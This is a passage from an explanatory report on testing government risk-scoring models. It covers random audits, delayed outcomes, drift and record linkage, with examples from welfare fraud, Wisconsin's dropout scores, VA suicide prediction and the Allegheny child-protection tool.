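Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. A trial of this size can rule out large effects across all referrals, but its estimates are less precise for the children at highest risk. If those children make up a tenth of the referrals and are split evenly by race and between the two halves of the trial, each of the four groups has about 120 children. For an outcome that affects one child in five, the margin of error on the difference in the score's effect between the racial groups would be about 14 percentage points either way.

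### Burden, cost and rare outcomes

The main objection to random checks is that they burden people nobody has reason to suspect. In the running example, 294 of the 300 randomly selected claimants had done nothing wrong. The agency already investigates 700 honest claimants because of the model's flags, so the random checks raise that number by about 40%.

How much this matters depends on the check. The median delay for a flagged advance that DWP eventually approves is only one day, but the applicant may have no other money and may have to find extra evidence. Targeted Case Review is more demanding. Claimants get two weeks to send in documents and then have an interview, and DWP can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, quotes a man who said his review put him under serious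 "psychological strain".

An agency can reduce the burden by checking employers' and other agencies' records before it contacts the claimant, and by not suspending anyone's payments just because the lottery picked them. A lottery also spreads the burden evenly, whereas the advances model places more of it on older people and foreigners. Random checks can also protect claimants, since reviewing a few random files could have spared thousands of people a false accusation by MiDAS.

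Cost is a weaker objection to random checks. According to the National Audit Office, DWP paid a contractor about £42 million to review nearly 155,000 claims for Targeted Case Review, or roughly £270 each. At that price, 300 random checks would cost about £81,000 and 1,200 about £325,000. Having a caseworker check an advance request would probably cost much less.

The larger drawback is that staff could have found more fraud in the same time. Investigators who open 300 flagged claims find about 90 wrong ones, while 300 random claims yield six. An agency with a fixed number of investigators therefore finds about 84 fewer wrong claims when it uses 300 checks to measure its recall. That loss is reasonable once a year, but few agencies would accept it every week.

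Giving claims just below the threshold a higher chance of random selection can help, as long as every claim keeps some known chance and the evaluator weights the results accordingly. The gain is often modest. Suppose 100 of the 180 missed claims are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged claims, and the other 80 are spread over the remaining 8,000. Even the best split of 300 checks between the two groups reduces the margin of error by only about a tenth, because most of the uncertainty comes from the large low-risk group.

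When the outcome is rare, random checks of any size an agency can afford will find few or no true cases. If one unflagged case in 1,000 is a true case, 300 checks will find none about three times out of four. An agency would need 6,000 checks to find six, on average. It can share a sample with other agencies that use the same model, or combine results from several years, but the model or the people it scores may change over that time.

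In child protection and the courts, random checks are a problem more because of what they involve than how many are needed. Few people would accept investigating randomly chosen families to see whether they harm their children. A court would have to release some randomly chosen defendants it would otherwise jail, putting other people at risk. When checks are this intrusive or dangerous, randomising who sees the score is usually the only form of randomisation an agency can defend.

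## How can a model be tested when its outcomes take years?

An investigator can usually find out within weeks whether a randomly selected benefit claim was wrong. But an evaluator testing a model that predicts whether a thirteen-year-old will graduate has to wait years for the outcome, and meanwhile has to decide how to count the cases that don't have one yet.

### Cases that are still open

The follow-up window is the time that must pass after a prediction before anyone can record its outcome. If a model predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next six months, a flagged patient who has stayed out of hospital for two months is not yet a false alarm. Evaluators often count such patients as negatives anyway, because their files contain no admission.

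Suppose the model flags 100 patients on the first of every month. In each group, or cohort, 30 will go into hospital within six months, five each month. An evaluator opens the files on 1 July.

| Flagged on 1st of | Months of follow-up | Admitted so far | Will be admitted within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| February | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| March | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| April | 3 | 15 | 30 |
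| May | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| June | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | | 105 | 180 |

If the evaluator treats everyone without an admission as a false alarm, precision is 105 out of 600, or 17.5%, when the true figure is 30%. Monthly precision falls from 30% for January to 5% for June, so a manager might conclude that the model had stopped working.

Recall may still be accurate, because the recent admissions are missing from both its numerator and its denominator. But if flagged patients tend to go into hospital sooner than other patients, early figures will overstate recall.

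The simplest remedy is to use only cohorts whose follow-up window has closed. In this example, that leaves only the January cohort. It gives the correct answer of 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 40%, and the evaluator learns only about the oldest predictions.

Weighting for incomplete follow-up uses all six cohorts:

weight of an admission = number of cohorts ÷ number of cohorts followed long enough to show it

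An admission in a patient's first month counts once because it could appear in any of the six cohorts, while one in the sixth month counts six times because it could appear only in the January cohort. The files contain 30 first-month admissions with a weight of 1, 25 second-month admissions with a weight of 1.2, and so on down to five sixth-month admissions with a weight of 6. Each month of follow-up therefore contributes 30 weighted admissions, for a total of 180 out of 600, or 30%.

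The method assumes that the newer cohorts will behave like the older ones. In the example, all that it adds for the sixth month is based on five patients from January, who may have been unusual if there was a flu outbreak that winter. The same weights can account for people who leave the records early, such as pupils who move to another state, but only if leaving is unrelated to the outcome. Pupils who often move may well be more likely to drop out.

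Records can also arrive late. The evaluator's file may not yet show that a patient died within the window, so a cohort is ready for testing only after both the window and the usual reporting delay have passed.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. Each year it estimated every middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, family income and race. High-school counsellors used the eighth-grade score to decide which new pupils to look at first. More than four years pass between that score and the graduation date it predicts.

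Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) had nearly a decade of the department's data for *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Only four cohorts of eighth graders, about 215,000 pupils, had both a score and a graduation record. They were due to graduate between 2018 and 2021.

| DEWS category | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |
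| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |

Wisconsin's DEWS ranked pupils in the right order, but its precision was only about 30%. The Markup reported the same weakness, finding that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted a pupil would not graduate on time. Unlike a benefits office, Wisconsin also had outcomes for the pupils it did not flag, so recall can be calculated. On the study's rounded figures, the high-risk group contained between a third and a half of the pupils who failed to graduate on time.

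DEWS also ranked students less accurately in live use than early work had predicted. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen graduate gets a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate. The predicted AUC was 0.86, but the AUC for the four cohorts was 0.80.

The scores were too low for everyone, especially White pupils. Among pupils with an 80% graduation rate, White pupils scored around 0.35 and others closer to 0.6. A school that worked down the list from the lowest score would therefore reach White pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races.

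#### What the individual scores added

The researchers then asked whether the state needed to score individual children at all. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on data about the pupil's surroundings, such as school size, spending and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils whose records they had not used in training. Of the 11% of pupils the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% the surroundings-only model rated most at risk.

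Individual facts raised precision from 32% to 39%, so the full model found about a fifth more pupils who would not graduate. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters. If extra help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, whether that chance was 61% or 68%, either list would produce the same number of extra graduates.

The argument depends on that assumption about how much the help achieves. If a tutor instead prevents one in eight dropouts, helping the pupils on the individual list prevents about a fifth more dropouts. The researchers acknowledge that the school-level model also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. But it needs no personal data, and it points to remedies, such as smaller classes, that individual scores cannot trigger.

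#### Whether the flags changed the outcomes

Liu and colleagues note that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so the department can't tell which flagged pupils graduated only because somebody helped them.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the high-risk label by comparing pupils just above and just below its threshold. These pupils were almost identical, so any gap in their graduation rates would probably come from the label. The label seemed to raise on-time graduation by about five percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of two points to a rise of 12. Even if the label had raised every flagged pupil's chance of graduating by 12 points, about 58% of them would have graduated without it, so most of the flags were false alarms, whatever the schools did in response.

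The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction took the scores off its school dashboards on 12 October 2023. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) links the removal to its own investigation of the system's racial inequities. In its letter to school districts, the department called the step a pause to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff". On its dashboard page, it tells districts to rely on local data while it evaluates the system's future. Pupils who were in eighth grade in 2022–23 are not due to graduate until 2027, so nobody can yet finish testing the system.

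### Veterans and the death register

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a model that predicts over a much shorter period, but the outcome records take a long time to arrive. Its REACH VET programme estimates each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. Every month it flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk, about 6,300 people, so that clinicians can review their care and contact them.

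VA cannot rely on its own files for the label, because reports from its hospitals and clinics identify only about one in three suicides among its patients, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, an official in VA's suicide prevention office. VA therefore joins its patient records to death certificates from the National Death Index, which take a long time to arrive. VA's 2025 report on veteran suicide used certificates only through 2023, according to Roy's *Ongoing efforts to reduce Veteran suicide rates*. A government shutdown delayed the report until February 2026, according to MDedge's *Veteran Suicide Rate Declines Slightly, VA Report Shows*. The report did not cover a prediction made on 1 January 2024, although the prediction's window had closed that same month, two years before publication.

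In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated the scores of about 6.3 million patients for five months of 2018 and compared them with what happened to those patients over the next 30 days.

| Outcome within 30 days | All patients, monthly average | Flagged patients, monthly average | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
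| Suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| Suicide or recorded attempt | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 14.5% |

Flagged patients died by suicide 19 times as often as other patients, but 98% of the deaths were among people the model had not flagged. Low precision was partly unavoidable, because only 179 people died, so even a perfect model that had to flag 6,300 people could not have exceeded 2.8% precision. A perfect model would, however, have flagged all 179, for a recall of 100%.

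The model scores much better when the label includes attempts, which VA takes from its own records. Attempts are far more common than deaths, and the people who make them may be easier to identify. But the label may also inflate the model's score, because flagged patients see clinicians more often and VA probably records a larger share of their attempts than of other patients'.

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) examined whether the programme saves lives by comparing flagged patients with those just below the threshold, before and after the programme began. Its death records ended in 2021, so only patients flagged by the end of 2019 had a full 24 months of follow-up. The six-month analysis had 266,246 observations, and the 24-month analysis had 178,048.

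The programme had no detectable effect on suicide over either follow-up period. Over 24 months, the estimated effect was an 8% reduction, with an interval from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. An earlier study, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, had found about 5% fewer documented suicide attempts among flagged patients. Dent and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect even a 10% change in suicides over a year, so their study can't show whether deaths fell in line with attempts.

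### Cancers found between screenings

Public breast screening has a natural follow-up window, the time until the next appointment. If radiologists miss a tumour, it may cause symptoms and be diagnosed before then. Doctors call this an interval cancer. The screening programme learns of it only if someone links its records to the later diagnosis.

Sweden's MASAI trial used interval cancers to test AI-supported reading of mammograms (breast X-rays). Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI in the trial scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main result appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and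 specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met that test. It shows that radiologists can read far fewer images without missing many more cancers, but it does not prove that AI reduces the number missed.

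The improvement in recall needs more careful interpretation. Based on the published rates, screening with AI found about 338 cancers and missed about 82 that surfaced within the window, while standard screening found about 262 and missed about 93. About 65 more cancers therefore came to light in the AI group, although randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers.

Some of those extra tumours probably have counterparts in the control group that will be detected only after follow-up ends, which would mean standard reading missed more than its measured recall suggests. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many there are of each kind.

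### Early signs in place of the final outcome

Evaluators who cannot wait for the final outcome may have early signs that predict it, such as a pupil's ninth-grade results. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines such signs into one estimate of a programme's long-term effect. The method needs data from a trial of the new programme, where only the early signs are known, and from older cases where both they and the final outcome are known.

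Let Y be the final outcome, S the early signs and X the facts known beforehand. The older cases give the surrogate index, which is the average outcome for people with given early signs and background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The evaluator calculates this index for everyone in the trial and compares the two halves. In a randomised trial,

long-term effect = average of μ(S, X) with the programme − average of μ(S, X) without it

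Suppose 95% of past pupils who passed all their ninth-grade courses graduated, compared with 65% of the rest. In a trial, tutoring raises the share who pass everything from 60% to 70%. The average index, which is the predicted graduation rate, is 86% with tutoring and 83% without it. Years before anyone in the trial graduates, researchers can therefore estimate that tutoring raises the graduation rate by three percentage points.

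The estimate is right only if the programme affects graduation solely through the early signs, so that two pupils with the same results and background are equally likely to graduate whether or not they had a tutor. Statisticians call this assumption surrogacy. If tutoring also makes pupils like school more, the true effect will be larger than three points. If it mainly teaches them to pass ninth-grade tests, the true effect will be smaller. The older cases must also follow the same pattern as the new ones, an assumption that Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers can't test either assumption until they have long-term outcomes for the people in the trial.

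The researchers checked the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, for which they had nine years of employment records. They hid the later years, built the index from data on three other places in the state, and compared the estimates with the true effect, a rise of 6.4 percentage points in average employment.

| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index estimate | Average effect in those quarters |
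|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

The assumption clearly failed with one quarter of data, because the programme's effect grew over the following months and first-quarter employment could not reflect an effect that had yet to appear. After six quarters the index was close to the true effect, while the average of the early effects was nearly double it because the gains later faded. But nobody in 1990 would have known that six quarters was enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of early signs that have matched long-term results in several past trials.

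Hidden influences can also bias the index, a problem that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses. If supportive parents make children more likely both to attend school and to graduate, past data will overstate how much attendance itself helps children graduate. A text-message reminder that raises attendance but leaves family life unchanged would then seem more effective than it is.

Technology companies have more experience with this than governments do. Most of the 26 experts at a workshop described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In one exception, Facebook weakened its ranking rules against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. The participants concluded that nothing replaces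 a well-run long-term experiment.

Averaging the index over flagged pupils also gives a provisional estimate of the model's precision, provided that X includes everything the model used to flag them. This estimate does not depend on the surrogacy assumption, because the flag adds no information beyond X. It does depend on new pupils following the same pattern as earlier pupils, and they won't if the flag brings help that changes their chances in ways the early signs do not show.

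### Models that age while evaluators wait

Drift is a change, after a model's training, in the cases or in how their records relate to the outcome. Long outcome windows make drift hard to avoid. When a model goes into use, the newest labeled cases in its training data are already one window old, and the first results on its live predictions arrive one window later. Reporting delays lengthen both gaps.

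The department trained a new DEWS model each year on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. The model for eighth graders in 2020–21 used data on pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Its first full test could come only in 2025, when the 2020–21 eighth graders were due to graduate, nine years after the newest training cohort was in eighth grade.

Annual retraining keeps a model more current, but each test then evaluates a model that the department has already replaced. VA instead kept its 2017 formula for eight years. Its first model used data from 2009 to 2011. Harris and colleagues published their test on 2018 patients in October 2025, four months after VA had switched to REACH VET 2.0. The new version was trained on data from patients observed between 2016 and 2019, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical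 attention to complex patients*. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it adds military sexual trauma and partner violence as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity. The 2018 results are therefore weak evidence of how well the current model treats different groups.

While they wait, agencies can compare new cases with the training cases. Lenders often use the population stability index, which adds up the following quantity over bands of the score:

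(share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

Suppose 80% of the training cases had low scores, 15% medium and 5% high, and the shares are now 70%, 20% and 10%. The index is about 0.06, and lenders usually treat anything below 0.1 as stable. But if the agency investigates everyone with a high score, its workload has doubled. The share of flagged cases is a simpler warning sign, but it doesn't work for REACH VET, which always flags 0.1% of patients.

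Neither check detects a change in how pupils' records relate to their outcomes. If a state makes it easier to graduate, more pupils with the same records will graduate. Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the measure began in 2009–10, according to the state's Department of Public Instruction. A model trained on years with lower rates would predict too many dropouts and, with a fixed threshold, flag too many pupils, even if it still ranked them correctly.

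An evaluator can catch this sort of change by comparing cohorts at the same age. In the hospital example, precision seemed to fall from 30% to 5%, but every cohort had five admissions in its first month, so the model had not deteriorated. If June's cohort had shown only two, the evaluator would have been warned five months before that cohort's window closed. With numbers that small, the drop could also be chance, so the agency would need to see the same fall in July's cohort before acting.

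## How are two agencies' records joined to test a model?

VA learns of most suicides among its patients only by finding those patients in the national file of death certificates. This is an example of record linkage, which means finding the records in two datasets that belong to the same person. The datasets usually don't share a reliable identity number, so the evaluator has to decide whether two records with similar names and dates describe one person or two. Wrong decisions change the model's measured accuracy.

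### Deciding whether two records match

The evaluator starts by cleaning both agencies' files. One clerk may have typed "O'Neill" and another "ONEILL", or a clerk who did not know a birth date may have entered 1 January 1900. A program puts names and dates into a common form and replaces placeholders like this date with blanks. Otherwise, two children with the same placeholder would appear to share a birth date.

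Exact matching accepts a pair of records only if certain fields are identical, such as the Social Security number, or the name, sex and date of birth together. It rarely joins records from two different people, but a single typing error can make it miss a match. Evaluators therefore often match the remaining records probabilistically, weighing the fields that agree against those that differ. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, published the theory of probabilistic matching in 1969.

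The method needs two probabilities for each field. The probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person is m, which is below one because people move house and clerks make mistakes. The probability that it agrees by coincidence, when the records belong to different people, is u. Then

weight if the field agrees = log2(m / u)

weight if the field differs = log2((1 − m) / (1 − u))

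Suppose a child-protection office has a file on Katherine Nowak, a girl born on 14 March 2009, and a hospital has one on Catherine Nowak, a girl with the same birth date but a different postcode. The values of m and u here are invented but plausible.

| Field | m | u | Comparison | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.002 | Agrees | +8.89 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.005 | Differs | −3.31 |
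| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.0002 | Agrees | +12.26 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | Agrees | +0.99 |
| Postcode | 0.70 | 0.02 | Differs | −1.71 |
| Total | | | | +17.1 |

Agreement on birth date counts for much more than agreement on sex, because strangers seldom share a birth date but half of them share a sex. The total of 17.1 means this pattern is about 142,000 times (2 to the power 17.1) as likely if the records belong to one girl as if they belong to two.

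Even with a likelihood ratio of 142,000, the two records may belong to different girls, because very few of the possible pairs are genuine. If the office has files on 10,000 children, the hospital has files on 50,000, and 2,500 children appear in both, there are 500 million possible pairs, of which one in 200,000 is genuine. Dividing 142,000 by 200,000 gives odds of about 0.7 to 1, or a 41% chance that Katherine and Catherine are the same girl.

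A better program treats the two spellings as a near match. If first names are nearly identical in 6% of genuine pairs and 0.1% of other pairs, the first name adds 5.9 instead of subtracting 3.3. The total rises to 26.3 and the probability to 99.8%.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule gives each pair of records a score and sets two thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and leaves the rest for staff to examine. The score depends on m and u, the probabilities that a field agrees when two records belong to the same person and when they don't. Software can estimate m and u from the patterns of agreement in the files, or staff can estimate them by checking some pairs by hand. To save time, most programs compare only records that already share something, such as a birth year, so they miss pairs where a clerk mistyped the year. Agencies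 can also match encoded identifiers without showing each other the names.

Adding the weights assumes that the fields agree or differ independently, and in families they don't. Twin sisters at one address share a surname, a birth date, a sex and a postcode. With the figures above, the program would give a 97% chance that they are the same child.

### What missed matches do to a test

Suppose a model flags 1,000 children, and 150 of them later go to hospital with an injury. If the linkage finds 80% of the children who are in both files, the evaluator sees 120 injuries and counts the other 30 children as false alarms. Measured precision is 12%, but true precision is 15%. The evaluator can't pick out those 30, because they look the same in the linked file as children who were never hurt.

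Matching usually fails more often in some groups than in others. Children are harder to match if their parents use different surnames, if clerks have spelled a foreign name several ways, or if they have no Social Security number. Uneven matching then creates the same kind of false difference as uneven recording. If 10% of the children in each of two groups are injured, and the linkage finds 95% of the injured children in group A but only 70% in group B, the measured rates are 9.5% and 7%. If a model correctly gave both groups the same scores, the evaluator would conclude that it exaggerated the risk in group B.

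Uneven matching can also make a model look better than it is. Flagged families tend to have long files, with several addresses and a confirmed Social Security number, so they are easier to find in another dataset. If flagged children's records are matched more often than other children's, the model can appear to identify children at higher risk even when it does not.

False matches usually have the opposite effect, because they give some children another person's medical history. Suppose the true injury rates are 15% for flagged children and 5% for the rest. If the program matched one child in ten to the wrong patient, and 5% of those patients had an injury, the measured rates would be 14% and 5%.

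Staff can find false matches by reading a sample of linked files, as the UCLA team did with 71 patients whom the state listed as dead. Missed matches are harder to count. One way to count them is to take people who must be in both files, such as children whom the hospital reported to the child-protection office, and check how many the program finds in each group.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

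The best-known test of a public-sector model with linked records comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports a concern about a child to the county, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score to help with this decision.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how screeners use the score, which runs from 1 to 20. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it, so the score matters only for the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. The screener sees the highest score of any child in the household. If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, the county investigates by default,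 and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

#### Why the tool predicts foster care

*Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) explains why the designers, who wanted to predict harm to children, had no usable record of it. Deaths and critical injuries were too rare. In almost five years, only 21 children died or were critically injured more than 50 days after a call about them, and screeners had closed 10 of those calls without an investigation. Official findings of maltreatment were also unsuitable because they had no very meaningful definition in neglect cases.

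The designers chose to predict whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The designers kept 112 of more than 800 variables, drawn from records of child protection, jail, juvenile probation, welfare benefits and treatment for mental illness or addiction. In a test on cases they had set aside, the AUC for foster placement was about 0.77.

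One advantage of using foster placement as a label is that the investigators and caseworkers who later handle the case never see the score. But they probably learn much of the same family history, and a parent's old jail record could both raise the score and make a caseworker more inclined to remove the child. The designers acknowledged the concern that such a model predicts how the child-protection system responds to a family, regardless of the real danger. To test this, they needed outcomes that the county did not decide.

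#### The hospital test

A trusted third party linked the county's reports to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh by first name, last name, date of birth and Social Security number. Of 64,371 children, 16,371 had been to the hospital's emergency department or stayed as inpatients. The published figures do not separate the other 48,000 into children who never went there and children whose records the linkage missed. The designers dropped 33,081 hospital records, almost a fifth of the total, because they lacked a diagnosis or an admission time.

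*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020), published in a medical journal, presents the main results. The study covered 47,305 children reported between April 2010 and May 2016. It compared the 5% who had the highest scores with the 50% who had the lowest.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Highest 5% | Lowest 50% |
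|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 (95% interval 13.1–15.9) | 4.9 (4.7–5.2) |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 (1.5–2.6) | 0.2 (0.2–0.3) |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 (0.6–1.4) | 0.1 (0.1–0.1) |

The highest-scoring children were three times as likely as the lowest-scoring half to have a recorded injury, and about ten times as likely to have one from abuse. The tool therefore does more than predict the county's own decisions. But it is still far from identifying the abused children, since 98% of the highest-scoring group had no recorded injury from abuse. The lowest-scoring half was ten times as large as that group, so each contained roughly 50 children with a recorded injury from abuse.

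The researchers also compared visits for cancer, which maltreatment does not cause. If high-scoring children had more injuries on file only because they lived nearer the hospital, or because their records were easier to link, they should have had more cancer visits too. The study found no association between score and cancer.

The cancer check was sensible but weak, because childhood cancer is so rare that the 2,400 or so children in the top group would have included only a few cases. Children with cancer also end up at a specialist hospital wherever they live, while parents can take a child with a broken wrist to the nearest emergency room or to none. Accidental falls are a better guide to how readily families use the hospital. In the 2017 report, 5.25% of children with the highest score had been there after a fall, against 3.79% of those with the lowest. General hospital use might explain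 that ratio of about 1.4, but it doesn't explain the ratio for physical assault, which was about 17.

#### What the test leaves open

The hospital records run from 2002 to 2015 and the reports start only in 2010, so some of the injuries may have come before the score that was supposed to predict them. An injury can also lead to the score, because doctors must report suspected abuse and each report adds to the family's file. In one of their 2017 analyses, the designers therefore left out reports made within 30 days after a hospital visit. Their separate test on deaths and near-deaths included children whom nobody had reported until after the death or near-death.

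Children treated at hospitals other than Pittsburgh's children's hospital count as unhurt, and the error is worse for families who live far from it. The records also end before the county began using the tool, so the score could not have influenced what happened to these children. This makes the test cleaner, but it does not cover later versions of the tool.

Families the authorities already watch may also have more recorded injuries, because more professionals see their children and a doctor who knows the family's history may be quicker to record abuse. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to miss it if the child was White.

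One of the 2020 findings could reflect errors in the linkage. The tool was particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children, and the designers concluded that the county might be protecting them too little. But the results would have looked much the same if the linkage had missed a larger share of Black children's hospital visits than of White children's. Ruling that out would require match rates for each racial group.

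Above all, the test measured an association, so it can't show that giving screeners the score makes children safer. Showing that takes an experiment, like the Northampton trial, preferably with hospital records as the outcome. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe such an experiment by Grimon and Mills (2022), who gave child-protection workers access to a risk score at random and found fewer hospitalisations for child injuries when the workers had it.

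### New Zealand and San Diego

A New Zealand study avoided some of these weaknesses by using all the country's births. In *Injury and mortality among children identified as at high risk of maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein (2018) built a model on children born in 2010 to predict an official finding of maltreatment. They then applied it to the 60,006 children born in 2011 and followed them to the age of three, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018), which published the study.

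NEJM Journal Watch explains that the researchers chose injury and death as outcomes because a model trained on official findings might have learned only which families officials watch. Death is the stronger check because a child's death is recorded whether or not a social worker knows the family. Post-neonatal deaths (those after the first four weeks of life) were 4.8 times as common among the 10% of children with the highest scores as among the other children. For the highest 20%, the ratio was 4.2.

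These ratios imply that the top 10% accounted for about a third of the deaths and the top 20% for about half. That is good recall for a prediction that uses only what officials know when a child is born. The ratios do not show that maltreatment killed these children, because poverty and poor health raise the risk of both an official finding of maltreatment and an early death. The model may partly be identifying poor families.

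Putnam-Hornstein, Prindle and colleagues (2021) used linked records from San Diego County to test a statewide California model that predicts future involvement with child protection. They added the county's hospital records to child-protection, birth and death records that others had already linked. The model's risk level was strongly associated with injuries from maltreatment and had no relationship with other medical visits. The research firm Mathematica published their report and summarises the findings in *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk*.

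All other medical visits are a much better comparison than cancer, because they are common and depend on how readily a family goes to hospital. This comparison does not show whether doctors record maltreatment more readily in families they know are under suspicion.

All three studies found results in the same direction, in different places and with different models. Emily Putnam-Hornstein co-wrote all three and Rhema Vaithianathan worked on two, and both helped to design the Allegheny tool. Researchers with no stake in such tools have not had the same access to linked hospital data, so there is little independent confirmation.

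### The critics and the designers

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal campaign group, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organisation, published a critical analysis of the Allegheny tool's design. They objected that the tool relies on records of jail, probation and publicly funded treatment, which do not cover parents who pay for private treatment. They also objected that some of these facts stay in the calculation permanently. A parent who has ever been in the county jail, for example, can do nothing to remove that fact, however long ago it was.

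The ACLU also objected to using the highest score in the household. If each of three siblings had a separate one-in-twenty chance of the top score, the family would have a 14% chance of getting it. Siblings' scores are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but large families are still more likely to get the top score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that referrals involving Black children tend to involve more children.

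The designers respond that the score uses only information that screeners could already look up but often had no time to read. They left out race because adding it raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.77. They also stress that people make the decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study of a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, which screeners were less likely to follow. The complaint about private treatment remains unanswered, and leaving out race achieves little if jail and welfare records carry much of the same information.

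Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to test whether the tool made racial disparities larger or smaller than they were when screeners worked alone. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points.

For removals from home, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county has to investigate them whatever the score. Any other reform that narrowed the racial gap should have narrowed it among those reports too. Compared with that group, the tool cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

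This is good evidence that the tool did not widen the disparities that worried the ACLU, at least up to 2019. The evidence that decisions also became more accurate is weaker. The researchers found fewer false positives and false negatives for both Black and White children, but they defined these errors by whether the county later removed the child. An investigation that brought a family useful help and left the child at home would probably count as an error. Linked hospital records would test accuracy better, and two of the study's three authors had used such records before.

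### Federal prisoners and arrest records

Outcome records are easier to link in criminal justice, because a national body already collects them. US federal prisons score prisoners with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, which the government developed under the First Step Act of 2018. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards leaving prison early for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those at minimum or low risk can earn five more days.

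PATTERN predicts whether someone will be arrested or return to federal custody within three years of release. The Federal Bureau of Prisons has records of who returns to its own prisons, but local police make most arrests, which can happen in any state. The FBI gathers their reports into national criminal histories, which are based on fingerprints, so a misspelled name matters much less than it did in Pittsburgh.

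The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Recidivism of Federal Violent Offenders* joined the commission's own files to FBI records from all state and federal agencies. For a later report, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) added the prison bureau's data on who had taken part in work and vocational programmes.

A single state's records would miss arrests in other states. Suppose 1,000 people settle in one state after prison and 448 are rearrested or sent back to prison, which matches the national rate. If one in eight of those 448 was arrested only in another state, the state's files would show 392, or 39% instead of 45%. Recidivism would seem lower in cities on a state border than in cities in the interior. Even the national file has gaps, which may be why the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism and Reentry* programme collects data from both the FBI and the states.

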